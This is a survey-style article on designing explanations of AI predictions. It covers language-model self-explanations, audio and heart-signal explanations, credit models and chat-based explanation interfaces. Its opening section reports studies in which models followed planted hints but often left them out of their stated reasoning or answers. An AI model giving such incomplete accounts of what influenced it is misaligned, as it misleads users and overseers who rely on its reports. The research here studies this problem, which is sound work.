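A developer can get a language model to explain an answer just by asking. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a basic reason to doubt the explanation: the model writes it as it writes any other text, without access to the process that produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

Researchers can test these accounts by adding a known influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. If a hint changed a model's answer, a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. The models did so in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Research from 2025 had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

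These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The figures also come from multiple-choice tests with planted hints, so a designer can't use them to predict how often a particular product will leave something out.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer may omit what the reasoning contained. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two texts in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

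| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answer would therefore have seen no sign of the hint in about two thirds of cases. The true gap may be smaller, because Young searched for keywords such as "pattern" and "consistent", which can turn up in long reasoning by chance. The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models, so a developer has to test the model that the product will use.

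Showing users the full reasoning would reveal more, but they may not notice its flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. *ReTrace* (2025) turned long reasoning into interactive diagrams, which helped people understand its structure but not judge whether the answer was right. Participants made 17 of 18 judgements correctly with the plain text and 16 or 17 with the diagrams, but the questions were easy, which left little room for improvement.

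### Self-explanations that software can check

Counterfactuals have an advantage over other self-explanations because software can test them. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-weight models to label a text and then edit it as little as possible to change their own label. For the restaurant review, a model might delete "not". The researchers gave the edited text back to the model and counted the explanation as faithful if the label changed.

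The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. A prompt meant to improve the explanations had a mixed effect. It told models to name the words behind their decision first and then edit those words. The edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked as evidence. A designer who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have chosen that prompt, even though its edits changed the label less often.

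Agreement between a model's explanations is limited evidence that they are accurate. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. For Claude 4.6, the details the model called important matched the ones it changed in its counterfactuals relatively well, but both explanations could be wrong in the same way.

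An interface can run Kalyvas and colleagues' test every time, with one more call to the model, and hide any edit that fails. The test works for labels, but a long generated answer has no label to change. The closest equivalent may be to remove a source and check whether the model still makes the same claim.

The wording on the screen should not go beyond what the developer has tested:

| What the interface shows | Wording the evidence supports | Wording that claims too much |
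|---|---|---|
| Reasons given in the answer | "Arguments for this answer" | "How the AI decided" |
| Reasoning written before the answer | "The model's written reasoning, which may leave out things that influenced it" | "Everything the model considered" |
| A counterfactual that passed the test | "Without 'not', the model labels this review positive" | "The model chose its label because of 'not'" |

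The distinction has legal consequences in some sectors. A US lender that used a language model to assess applications could not safely copy the model's written reasons into a refusal notice, because the notice must state the factors the lender actually considered.

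## Explaining predictions from sound and other signals over time

Listeners have to hear a sound in order and at its own speed, so they can't scan a recording the way they can scan highlighted text. Developers usually avoid this problem by overlaying a heatmap on a spectrogram, but lay users must first learn to read spectrograms. Most people can recognise a dog's ear highlighted in a photograph, but few know what a highlighted region around 2,000 hertz at 0.8 seconds sounds like.

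*AudioViewer* (2020) suggests that spectrograms are hard to read. People who matched sounds by their pictures alone were right 65.5% of the time with spectrograms, compared with up to 87.9% with pictures a neural network generated from the sounds. In a second test, nine people learned to recognise spoken words by sight more slowly and less accurately from spectrograms than from the network's pictures.

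### What a heatmap on a spectrogram is good for

In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) introduced AudioMNIST, a set of 30,000 recordings of 60 people saying the English digits zero to nine. They trained networks to recognise either the digit or the speaker's gender, then drew heatmaps on the spectrograms.

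For gender, most of the colour in the heatmap lay at low frequencies, which suggested that the network relied on the pitch of the voice. To check this, the researchers stretched or squeezed the frequency axis so that men's voices had roughly the pitch of women's, and the reverse. Accuracy fell from about 96% to 20%, so the network now gave the opposite gender about four times in five. The researchers had interpreted the heatmap correctly, but only because they knew where pitch appears on a spectrogram. For the digits, even they found it hard to connect the coloured areas with speech sounds.

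A second pair of networks took the raw waveform as input, a list of 8,000 values per recording. When the researchers set the 1% of values with the highest relevance scores to zero, digit accuracy dropped from 92.5% to 77%, while zeroing random values barely changed it. The network therefore relied on the high-scoring values. Most readers would still find the scores useless, because a single value in a waveform means even less to them than a single pixel.

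Some heatmaps are also unfaithful to the model. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* reports that Grad-CAM heatmaps hardly changed when researchers replaced a sound classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. A heatmap that looks the same after the model has lost what it learned is poor evidence of how the model works, so developers should run this test before showing anyone a spectrogram heatmap.

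### Playing back the part that mattered

*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* reports that the AudioMNIST researchers later proposed "audible heatmaps" because people may find an explanation of sound easier to interpret when they can hear it. With a recording of a dog barking beside a road, the user would ideally hear only the bark. If she heard only the traffic, she would know that something was wrong with the model without needing to know what a spectrogram is.

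To produce such a clip, *Listenable Maps* trains a second network to draw a mask that keeps some parts of the spectrogram and removes the rest. Training favours masks where the classifier remains confident in its original answer when given only the kept part, but has low confidence in that answer when given only the remainder. Training also penalises large masks, to discourage keeping everything. Many classifiers work on a compressed spectrogram that software can't turn back into sound, so the method applies the mask to a full spectrogram and takes the missing timing information from the original recording.

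Fifteen listeners rated the audio explanations from 0 to 100 for sound quality and for how well they matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted class. On five mixtures of two sounds, the new method averaged 64.0 and an earlier one, Listen-to-Interpret, averaged 50.8. Further training for better sound raised the new method's rating to 67.2 but made the explanations less faithful to the classifier. In a larger test on such mixtures, the classifier became more confident on 60.6% of recordings when given only the kept part, but on only 45.9% after the further training. The listeners knew the predicted class and did not have to predict or correct anything, so their ratings don't show whether they understood the classifier.

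Source separation is another way to get sounds that people recognise. The audioLIME method splits a recording into its sources, such as the singer and the drums in a song, and then scores how much each source contributed to the prediction. The user can hear a whole voice instead of scattered fragments. But the method can score only the sources that the software separated. If some of the drums leak into the vocal track, their contribution may be counted in the vocals' score.

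Playback shares the main weakness of heatmaps. If the interface plays the word "door" from an angry sentence, the user still has to guess whether the model responded to its volume, its pitch or the pause before it. Playback also takes time, and it won't work for a deaf user or in a noisy room, so the interface also needs a visual version.

### Contrasting clips and named cues

People often judge a voice by imagining how else it could have sounded. Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, built an interface around this habit for a model that recognises emotions in speech. Actors had recorded neutral sentences, such as "kids are talking by the door", in eight emotional tones. The interface offered three kinds of explanation:

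- A heatmap, drawn as a coloured bar along the words, so that nobody had to read a spectrogram.
- Contrasting clips, in which the same actor said the same sentence with another emotion.
- Named cues, which stated how the two clips differed in six everyday terms.

In these recordings, angry speech typically differed from happy speech as follows:

| Cue | Angry compared with happy |
|---|---|
| Shrillness | Higher |
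| Loudness | Higher |
| Average pitch | Similar |
| Pitch range | Similar |
| Speaking rate | Lower |
| Proportion of pauses | Higher |

Zhang and Lim first asked 14 people to think aloud while they labelled clips and looked at the AI's prediction and its explanations. Before seeing any explanation, some listened for shrillness or a flat voice, and one imagined how the sentence would sound in a neutral tone. Several noticed whether the voice rose or fell at the end of the sentence, which was not among the six cues. One participant thought the coloured bar showed how the tone went up and down. Others objected that it highlighted the gaps between words. Many found the contrasting clips intuitive, though one could barely tell neutral from calm. Some disagreed with the cues, for example on whether two clips had the same speaking rate.

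For the main experiment, Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who never played a clip. Each participant saw one of five versions of the interface. After eight practice clips with the correct answers, participants labelled 16 more without seeing the AI's prediction. They could divide their confidence among several emotions, and the main measure was how much they gave to the correct one. Because they made many comparisons, Zhang and Lim counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.005.

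| Explanation | Confidence in the right emotion, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | No improvement |
| Contrasting clips | Higher, but short of the threshold (p = 0.016) |
| Contrasting clips and cues | Higher (p = 0.0007) |
| Heatmap, clips and cues | No improvement |

Adding the heatmap to the most successful version removed that version's benefit. Participants still rated the full set as helpful, though one said he was "not sure how to apply" it. Zhang and Lim suspect that there was too much information. The table compares each version with the group that got no explanation, so a direct test between the last two versions would strengthen the case against the heatmap. Even so, these results give designers no reason to add a heatmap to clips and cues that already work.

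Part of the gain may have come from participants matching the voice to the reference clips. One participant described narrowing down the emotions, playing the clips for those that remained and choosing the closest match. This is a sensible way to label a voice, but someone could do it without learning anything about the model, so the clips might have helped just as much if no AI had been involved.

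Zhang and Lim also used only examples for which the model's prediction was correct and its explanations made sense. The experiment therefore can't show whether clips and cues help people notice errors or, as written reasons sometimes did for text, make them trust a wrong answer more. In practice, some cues would be wrong, because the model got only about 72% of the cue comparisons right.

The contrasting clips would be hard to provide in a real product. Zhang and Lim had planned to generate them by changing the emotion of the original voice, but a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7% of the altered clips, compared with 12.5% for guessing. So they used the actors' real recordings instead. A call centre, however, has no recording of the same customer saying the same sentence happily. Voice generators have improved a great deal since 2022 and might now produce usable clips.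 But the developer would have to check that the generator changed only the emotion, and customers might object to hearing their voices altered.

An interface can describe a clip's cues without a second recording by comparing the clip with a typical one. *Bridging Neural Representations* labels a three-second clip "loud" if its average energy is in the top quarter of the training clips and "soft" if it is in the bottom quarter. Similar rules produce "fast" and "slow" from the tempo, and "bright" and "dark" from the balance of high and low frequencies. The study uses these words to describe what parts of a network respond to, but treats them as shorthand for relative measurements, not exact descriptions of what people hear. "Louder than three quarters of the recordings" is therefore a more accurate label than "loud". Most listeners would also understand it, but they may need to hear an example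 of "bright".

### Written explanations of faked speech

Language models can turn technical evidence about a sound into sentences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, tried this on recordings in which parts of the speech were fake. They gave a language model either the recording alone or the recording with evidence from explanation methods, such as the times and frequencies marked by heatmaps. The model then described where the recording was abnormal and why.

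Twenty people rated 600 of these explanations. Each listened to five clips, read six versions of the explanation for each clip and picked a favourite. The table shows four of the versions. Correctness and specificity are ratings from 1 to 5, and the last column comes from a separate software check.

| Evidence given to the language model | Correctness | Specificity | Times chosen as favourite (of 5) | Stated time lay wholly inside the fake part |
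|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 3.15 | 1.90 | 0.35 | 4.9% |
| LIME from one detector | 3.35 | 3.50 | 0.65 | 81.1% |
| Four methods, mostly from one detector | 3.90 | 3.55 | 1.05 | 49.2% |
| The same methods from three detectors | 3.85 | 4.30 | 1.50 | 29.5% |

Evidence clearly improved the explanations. Raters most often preferred the version with evidence from three detectors and found it the most specific, but it gave a time inside the fake part much less often than the version with one detector. They rated the two about equally correct. The LIME version did best on timing partly because it marked very short stretches, which fit inside the fake part more easily. Detail seems to have impressed raters who could not easily check it by ear, so developers should check the stated times with software instead of relying on ratings.

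Li and colleagues used only fakes that all their detectors had caught, and told the raters that every clip was fake. The ratings therefore show how well an explanation seemed to fit a known fake. A journalist with a leaked recording doesn't know whether it is genuine, so she also needs to know what the system would write about a real voice. In one example, the language model supported a "genuine" verdict by describing the voice as clear and natural, with subtle breathiness, but a good fake might fit that description just as well.

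A heatmap from a fake-audio detector is also weak evidence when someone has a motive to tamper with the recording. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, showed that small changes to a recording can substantially alter the heatmap without changing the predicted label. They estimated how noticeable the changes would be using quality measures, not human listeners.

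### Heart sounds drawn the way doctors draw them

A diagram can sometimes explain a prediction from sound better than sound can. Doctors learn to recognise heart murmurs partly from diagrams that show how the volume changes during a heartbeat. In aortic stenosis, where a heart valve is narrowed, the murmur grows louder and then fades, so the diagram looks like a diamond. In mitral regurgitation, where another valve leaks, the volume stays roughly level.

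*Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) builds these shapes into a model that diagnoses valve disease from recordings. The model finds the murmur, fits each disease's shape to it and makes a prediction based partly on how well each one fits. The interface draws the best-fitting shape in red over a chart of the sound, and the user can also play the recording. A user who asks why the model rejected another disease can see how badly that disease's shape fits. Sometimes the shapes for two diseases fit equally well, and the murmur's timing distinguishes them, because one disease causes a murmur while the heart contracts and the other while it fills.

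Medical students preferred these diagrams to heatmaps on a spectrogram and to simpler heatmaps along the time axis. This is plausible because clinicians don't train on spectrograms. However, the study was qualitative, and Lim and colleagues could not recruit enough students to measure whether the diagrams improved diagnosis.

The best form of explanation depends on what the user has learned to read. For machine vibrations, Zhang and Lim suggest that trained engineers could use a heatmap on a spectrogram, which does not work for lay users. They also suggest playing a typical sound of engine failure or naming a cue such as "pinging", which might suit a driver who has never seen a spectrogram.

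### Heart traces and the chart clinicians know

Many signals over time, such as blood pressure, share prices and the heart's electrical activity, are already shown to people as charts. An explanation interface can use these familiar charts, but it can easily make them harder to read. For example, an electrocardiogram (ECG) usually has 12 leads, each recording the heart's electrical activity from a different angle, and clinicians expect them in a standard grid with calibration marks that show the scale.

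*ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) presents open-source software that keeps this layout and can add the explanation as a heatmap aligned with the trace or as a counterfactual trace drawn over the original in another colour. In one example, the original trace had almost no chance of being classified as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, while the counterfactual had a 77% chance. The main changes were a weaker P wave (the small bump before each beat) and irregular gaps between beats, both signs of the condition. But the counterfactual also contained irregularities that the condition does not explain, and a clinician could mistake these for part of the reason.

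The software also makes disagreements between explanation methods easy to see. In another example, four of six methods marked the P wave and the other two marked different places. If the majority was right, an interface that showed only one of those two would have pointed the clinician to the wrong place. Developers can check for such disagreements before choosing a method, but a clinician with a patient waiting can't be expected to resolve them.

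Heatmaps have the same problem on an ECG trace as on a waveform, because a single moment doesn't correspond to a named feature. Two points of the same height can mean different things if one is in the P wave and the other is in the QRS complex, the tall spike of the main heartbeat. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores whole waves. It uses a method related to SHAP that divides the prediction first among named regions and then among features inside them, such as the height and width of the QRS complex. The patient's age and sex get scores on the same scale, so a cardiologist can see whether the model relied on them more than on the trace.

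Like SHAP, GRAIL has to fill in whatever it leaves out. Replacing a wave with a flat line would give the model a heartbeat that no patient has, and its response to that unrealistic input might dominate the explanation, so GRAIL generates a plausible wave instead. The resulting explanation resembles the bar chart for a loan application, with "QRS complex" in place of "balance". Menadjiev and colleagues tested GRAIL with computed measures of faithfulness. It would be worth testing with cardiologists, who already reason in these units.

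*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) makes counterfactuals from the ECG traces of real patients. The system stores 27 typical traces, picks one with a different diagnosis, lines up its heartbeats with the patient's and copies only the parts that seem to matter into the patient's trace. This takes under a second because the system runs the slow comparisons, which took about 89 hours, in advance.

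The counterfactuals still change 78% of the values in the signal, a lot for an explanation meant to pick out the decisive parts. Lining up the heartbeats also cut the share of counterfactuals that led the model to the intended diagnosis from 100% to 81%, and to only 13% for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The interface should rerun the model on each counterfactual and hide those that fail, as it can with edited text.

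Three cardiology experts gave mostly positive first impressions of the displays' clarity. This is little evidence, but many studies in this field have less. Mozolewski and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology, which found that 43% did not validate their explanations and only 11% involved clinical experts. They also cite interviews in which clinicians doubted the relevance of counterfactuals because these describe hypothetical patients. Cappuccio and colleagues' review found hardly any interfaces for sound, and Zhang and Lim's experiment is nearly the only one to test whether explanations of sound improve people's decisions.

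### Showing how a model behaves over many hours

Intensive care units record vital signs continuously, and no clinician can read through thousands of hours of data to learn how a prediction model behaves. In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) developed a global explanation that consists of a few short stretches of data, each with the model's predictions plotted beside what happened.

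The method ranks stretches by how strongly they show a trend, a sudden change or a value outside the normal range. It then repeatedly picks the stretch least like those already chosen from among the highest-ranked ones. Its similarity measure allows for differences in timing, so two sharp drops in blood pressure count as alike even if one comes a minute later in its stretch.

Eini Porat and colleagues showed three intensive care clinicians examples from a model that predicts heart rate. The charts also included other vital signs, such as blood oxygen and breathing rate. Each clinician saw three sets of examples: one chosen by INSIGHTS, one by an older method called ProtoDash and one at random. With the INSIGHTS set, they commented on more kinds of behaviour, including how the model handled oscillations, which they didn't mention with either of the other sets. One clinician noticed that the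 model relied heavily on the latest three readings, which matched the way it was built. The clinicians rarely learned anything from the random examples.

However, the clinicians called the model good and trustworthy whichever set of examples they saw, so a favourable impression of a model may be weak evidence that the examples were informative. They also said they could not fully understand the model's decisions without knowing what had influenced each prediction, so the examples would need local explanations beside them. Showing the incoming shift the important moments from a patient's last few hours came up in two interviews as another use, though it had little to do with explaining the model.

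A larger study tested understanding directly, though it used share prices instead of patient data and students instead of clinicians. The 103 participants saw six examples from a simple model that predicted each price from the previous one, then tried to pick that model's predictions from three options. Participants who saw the INSIGHTS examples were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw the ProtoDash examples, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Both groups did better than the 33% expected from guessing, so both sets of examples taught people something about the model.

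## Serving several audiences with one model

A bank that uses one credit model has to explain it to the data scientist who checks it, the loan officer who relies on it and the customer who is refused credit. A tutorial for AI Explainability 360, IBM's toolkit of explanation methods, works through this case with real credit applications.

### The home-credit data

FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, released the data for a competition on explainable models. Each row is an anonymised application for a home equity line of credit (HELOC), which lets homeowners borrow against the part of their home's value that they own outright. Applicants asked for between $5,000 and $150,000. The 23 input columns summarise their credit reports, including how many accounts they have paid on time and how much of their card limit they use.

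A customer counts as "Bad" if she fell at least 90 days behind on payments at any point in the 24 months after opening the account, and as "Good" otherwise. The model therefore predicts repayment, and the bank decides what to do with the prediction. For simplicity, we assume the bank approves everyone labelled "Good" and refuses everyone labelled "Bad".

### What each audience receives

The data scientist needs to understand the whole model. She may have to present it to managers, compare it with a lending expert's knowledge or show a regulator that it complies with the law. The tutorial gives her a model that consists of two rules. It predicts "Bad" if either of these is true:

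- The external risk estimate is 75 or lower, and the applicant has at most 17 satisfactory accounts.
- The external risk estimate is 72 or lower, and the applicant has more than 17 satisfactory accounts.

The external risk estimate combines several risk markers into one score, where higher is better. These two rules are right for 69.7% of the test applications. A longer model, which adds up 36 weighted terms and uses 14 of the columns, is right for 72.6%. The data scientist can view this model as one curve per column. The curves show, for example, that most of the benefit of a longer credit history comes as the average account age rises from 52 to 84 months. A lending expert could judge whether that is sensible.

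Some evidence suggests that short rules suit this reader. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022), in *AI Explainability 360*, report that a similar pair of rules, with three conditions each, came first in FICO's evaluation for the competition. FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Their accuracy made up 70% of the score and their speed 30%. The winning model was about 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO did not disclose the scores, so the winning margin is not publicly known.

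In their 2019 paper on the toolkit, Arya and colleagues call the approved applicant Alice and the refused one Bob. Alice's figures in the table below are invented. The figures for Bob and the other two applicants come from the tutorial's training data, where Bob is applicant 4998. The last two rows follow from the two rules.

| | Alice | Bob | Applicant 4886 | Applicant 8403 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
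| External risk estimate | 80 | 65 | 65 | 57 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 20 | 7 | 24 | 5 |
| Decision | Approved | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Lowest estimate that would pass | 73 | 76 | 73 | 76 |

For the loan officer, the toolkit uses ProtoDash, which picks a few similar past applicants with the same result and gives each a weight. For each column, the toolkit calculates a similarity of e^(−d/s), where *d* is the difference between the two applicants and *s* is how much the column typically varies. Suppose the method matched Bob with applicant 8403, and both columns in the table typically vary by 10. The similarity would be e^(−0.8) = 0.45 for the risk estimate and e^(−0.2) = 0.82 for the number of accounts. If the officer looked further, she could find that only 50% of applicant 8403's accounts had never fallen behind, compared with 78% of Bob's, and might reasonably decide that the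 comparison is unfair to him.

The officer could also get written reasons in her colleagues' own words, if past officers had recorded their reasons and the developers had trained a model on them. Few banks are likely to have such records. To demonstrate this method, the IBM team had to generate 10,000 artificial employee records, with reasons why each employee might quit.

For customers, the toolkit offers the Contrastive Explanations Method, which looks for the minimum needed to keep a decision and the smallest addition that would have changed it. The method has to search for these in a neural network, but anyone can read them off the two rules. Alice would still have passed with an estimate of 73. Bob needed an estimate of 76, and more satisfactory accounts alone would not have helped him, because even with 18 he would have needed 73.

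This answer is correct, but it does not help Bob much. The external risk estimate is itself a score, so he can't raise it directly, and its name means little to applicants. The bank could trace the estimate back to things he recognises, such as late payments.

| Audience | Explanation | What decided the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Rules or curves for the whole model | The sector, because managers and regulators ask about the model as a whole |
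| Loan officer | Similar past applicants | The user, who has experience of reading files and must judge this one |
| Customer | What would have to differ | The user's goal, which is to get a different decision |

Tables allow all three forms, so the data type did not determine any of these choices. It affected the wording more, because the original column names suit only the data scientist.

The tutorial explains a neural network to the officer and the customer, but the rules and curves it gives the data scientist are separate models. She could approve the rules while the network rejects Bob for a reason that isn't in them. The 36-term model is more accurate than the network on the test data, so the bank could use it for the decisions and base all three explanations on it. If the bank keeps a complex model and trains the rules to imitate it, the data scientist also needs to know how often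 the rules' predictions differ from the model's.

### Looking up guidelines in HERMES

Cappuccio and colleagues built a website called HERMES to help designers combine constraints like these. It presents guidelines from their review as cards, each with a short description and a link to the paper behind it. Designers can filter the cards by domain, user type, AI model, AI task, explanation method and form of explanation. They can leave undecided items blank and get suggestions for those items and for ways to evaluate the design.

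Cappuccio and colleagues imagine a company that wants to explain a medical system to clinicians. In HERMES, the company selects "health", "neural network", "image classification" and "domain expert". HERMES then recommends counterfactuals, contrasting examples and decision rules, presented in words and pictures beside other information about the case. For evaluation, it suggests interviews and observing users.

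The example is inconsistent, since the system diagnoses cervical cancer from MRI scans in one sentence and checks blood tests for diabetes in the next. A scan and a table of blood values need very different explanations, yet data type is not one of the six filters. The AI task indicates the data type only if the designer chooses a label such as "image classification".

Cappuccio and colleagues have not evaluated HERMES with users, and they acknowledge that many of its guidelines are broad. Its suggestions reflect what published studies used or recommended, which may not be what works best. For the lending case, it could help a designer find relevant papers about customers or loan officers, but none of its filters deals with how to keep explanations consistent across audiences.

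### Separate views and layers

The most direct way to serve several audiences is to build a *separate view* for each. This keeps every screen short and makes access easy to control, so customers never see other applicants' files. However, the bank has to design and test three interfaces and update them all whenever the model changes.

Separate views fail when the answer to a reader's question appears only in another audience's view. If Bob phones about his letter, an officer who sees only similar applicants can't explain the letter's statement about his risk estimate. People in one role can also want several types of explanation. Arya and colleagues (2022) worked with a data science team at a large financial institution that wanted to know which features mattered in general, which had driven a particular decision, what small change would alter it, and whether similar cases got the same result.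 Those questions cover everything the tutorial divides among three audiences. A bank with separate views should therefore at least let its officers open the customer's view.

The alternative is *one view with layers*, in which everyone first sees a sentence that states the main point and can then open the contributions, the similar cases or the rules for the whole model. This avoids some duplicate work, but the designer has to find an order and a vocabulary that suit everyone. The bank still needs to restrict access to the officer's layer because it contains other people's records.

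Truss and colleagues found some support for combining text and charts. Their written explanations increased perceived understanding and trust in all seven scenarios, and the gains did not differ between local and global explanations. But they instructed the language model to mention any accuracy improvements from the original studies. One text, beside a heatmap of a circuit board, stated that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Some of the extra trust may have come from statements like this, which praise the tool without explaining the prediction.

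Layered explanations fail when readers stop at the first layer or take their answer from the wrong one. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, observed the second problem with a dashboard that showed explanations for a single patient next to explanations of the whole model. They asked five people with healthcare backgrounds which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. All five named the feature that mattered most across all patients, and two said they weren't sure whether the question was about the one patient or all of them. A heading such as "This patient only" might have prevented the mistake.

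A *conversational* interface lets readers ask for what they want, so designers don't have to decide in advance what each reader sees. But it has drawbacks and can fail in its own ways.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate views | Designing, testing and updating each one | The reader's question belongs to another view |
| One view with layers | Finding an order and wording for everyone | The reader stops too early or uses the wrong layer |
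| Conversation | Checking that the system understands questions | The reader doesn't know what to ask, or the system answers a different question |

### How a conversation produces an explanation

A language model could simply make up a plausible reason for Bob's refusal. To prevent this, developers have it choose among explanation methods and let ordinary software run them. In current systems, an exchange with Bob would go roughly like this:

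1. The developers write a list of functions, such as "contributions for one applicant" and "smallest change for one applicant". Each has a description and states what information it needs.
2. Bob types "Why was I refused, and what would change that?" The system sends his question, the recent conversation and the list to the language model.
3. The language model replies in a fixed format with the functions to run, here contributions and smallest change, both for applicant 4998.
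4. The bank's software runs them on the credit model.
5. The interface displays the results, either in text that the developers wrote beforehand or in sentences from the language model.

TalkToModel (Slack et al., 2023) established this approach with an older technique, using language models trained to translate questions into a special formal language. The best of them translated 76.8% correctly. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu et al., 2026) instead used general-purpose language models, which received a list of 20 functions and no special training. In one test question, a user who had asked to see case 38 then typed "What is the prediction and how to change it?", and the model had to run the prediction and counterfactual functions for that case. The best of four language models got 94 of 100 such questions right, and the worst got 74. The two systems were tested on different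 questions, so the gain over 76.8% is only approximate.

The remaining errors can be serious. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 requests about patients with possible heart disease. The best model picked the right functions and details about 90% of the time, but when a request conflicted with the earlier conversation, scores ranged from 13% to 87%. If the user didn't say which patient they meant, some models chose patient 0 or 1 without saying so. In a bank, the same error could give a user an accurate explanation of why the wrong applicant was refused. A bank should therefore limit each customer's chat to that customer's own application, and make the staff chat name the applicant in every answer.

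Barbu and colleagues never send the results back to the language model. This keeps patient records away from an outside company and prevents the model from misquoting results. However, the model also can't summarise them, so participants who asked for the single most important factor tended to get a ranked table.

### Chat compared with dashboards and menus

Krjutškov and colleagues compared their chat with a dashboard that offered the same explanations of a building's predicted energy use. Three energy specialists answered five questions with each. They got 15 of 15 answers right with the chat and 14 of 15 with the dashboard, and all three preferred the chat. However, they had all used the dashboard first, so they already knew the task when they used the chat.

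The clinical study by Barbu and colleagues varied the order but is nearly as small. They recruited ten people and excluded half because their questionnaires showed signs of AI-written answers or other misconduct. Four of the remaining five correctly identified the feature that mattered most for one patient when they used the chat, but none did with the dashboard. They also rated the chat easier to use and clearer, with a median advantage of two points on a five-point scale. Their median ratings of trust and likely future use did not differ.

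One of the five thought the chat's language model was making the medical predictions, which actually came from a small decision tree. Someone who confuses the two may trust a prediction because the chat is fluent, so the screen should show each component's name and function.

All three participants whom Barbu and colleagues interviewed wanted a combination of chat and dashboard, but a study of five people is too small to settle which interface is better. Even a single participant can reveal problems unrelated to that choice. One in Estonian primary care pointed out that family doctors there don't have one of the model's inputs and measure cholesterol in different units from those on the screen.

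*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, though with a planning program instead of a predictive model. The 131 participants planned a family's afternoon from 19 goals that could not all fit. Each goal was worth points, and the program could explain which goals conflicted. About half the participants chose their questions from a fixed menu, and the others could type anything or click on a question the system suggested.

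The chat group rated the explanations as more helpful than the menu group did, but their average scores did not differ significantly (20.8 and 20.5 points). Suggested questions made up 62% of the questions in the chat group. Fouilhé and colleagues had added the suggestions because people in a pilot study struggled to think of questions. Participants were therefore often using the chat as a menu that changed with the situation. A developer who doesn't have the resources to test a language model properly could start with a few well-chosen buttons.

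Conversation may also make people rely on the AI too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He et al., 2025) reported that people relied too heavily on an AI's advice with both a dashboard and a conversational interface, and that conversations run by language models made this worse. The small comparisons above can't rule this out, because they mainly tested whether people could find information and did not test whether people rejected bad advice.

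### Questions the explanation can't answer

Even a good explanation may leave out something people want to know. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people do in that case. They also used the HELOC data, but presented the cases as applications for a higher credit card limit. Their neural network used six of the columns to score each applicant's likelihood of approval.

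They first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. Participants saw three explanations for an applicant called Alex, who had scored 31. One showed SHAP contributions and another a counterfactual. The third was a set of curves, each of which showed how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. For each explanation, they answered four questions:

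- Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did a particular feature raise or lower it?
- Would increasing that feature raise or lower it?
- What could Alex change to score 50?

None of the explanations contained the answers to all four questions. Participants generally interpreted what an explanation showed correctly, but they rarely noticed when the answer was missing. Instead, they answered based on assumptions about how the explanation worked.

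All nine participants, for example, judged which features had mattered most by the slope or shape of the curves. This can be wrong, because a steep curve means that Alex's score would change a lot if his payment record changed. If his record is about average, it may have done little to set his score apart from other people's. Seven participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important. Four treated negative contributions as advice to increase a feature. One of them reasoned that "those three features contributed negatively, so their values were low".

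Xuan and colleagues then showed participants all three explanations at once, which together answered every question. Participants tended to pick a favourite and use it for everything. One, who had already ranked the features from the curves, saw that the contributions gave a similar ranking and took this as proof that curves show importance. Next, participants used a chat that answered each question with a suitable explanation, like the systems described above. Some still kept their mistaken beliefs. After reading about contributions, one still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones.

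These interviews are the study's only evidence that extra explanations don't reliably correct people's misunderstandings. They point to a gap in ordinary chat systems, which answer the new question without mentioning that the user has misread the earlier explanation.

The Explanation Navigator is a chat designed to close this gap. Its developers wrote notes on what each explanation is for, how the software computes it and what users can't conclude from it. When a user asks a question, the language model checks it against the notes for the explanation on the screen. The chat uses that explanation if it can answer the question. Otherwise, it tells the user why it can't and shows one that can. Suppose Bob reads that he needed a risk estimate of 76 and asks whether the estimate counted most against him. The chat would reply that the statement gives one change that would have altered the decision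 but doesn't measure how much each factor counted. It would then show him each factor's contribution to the decision.

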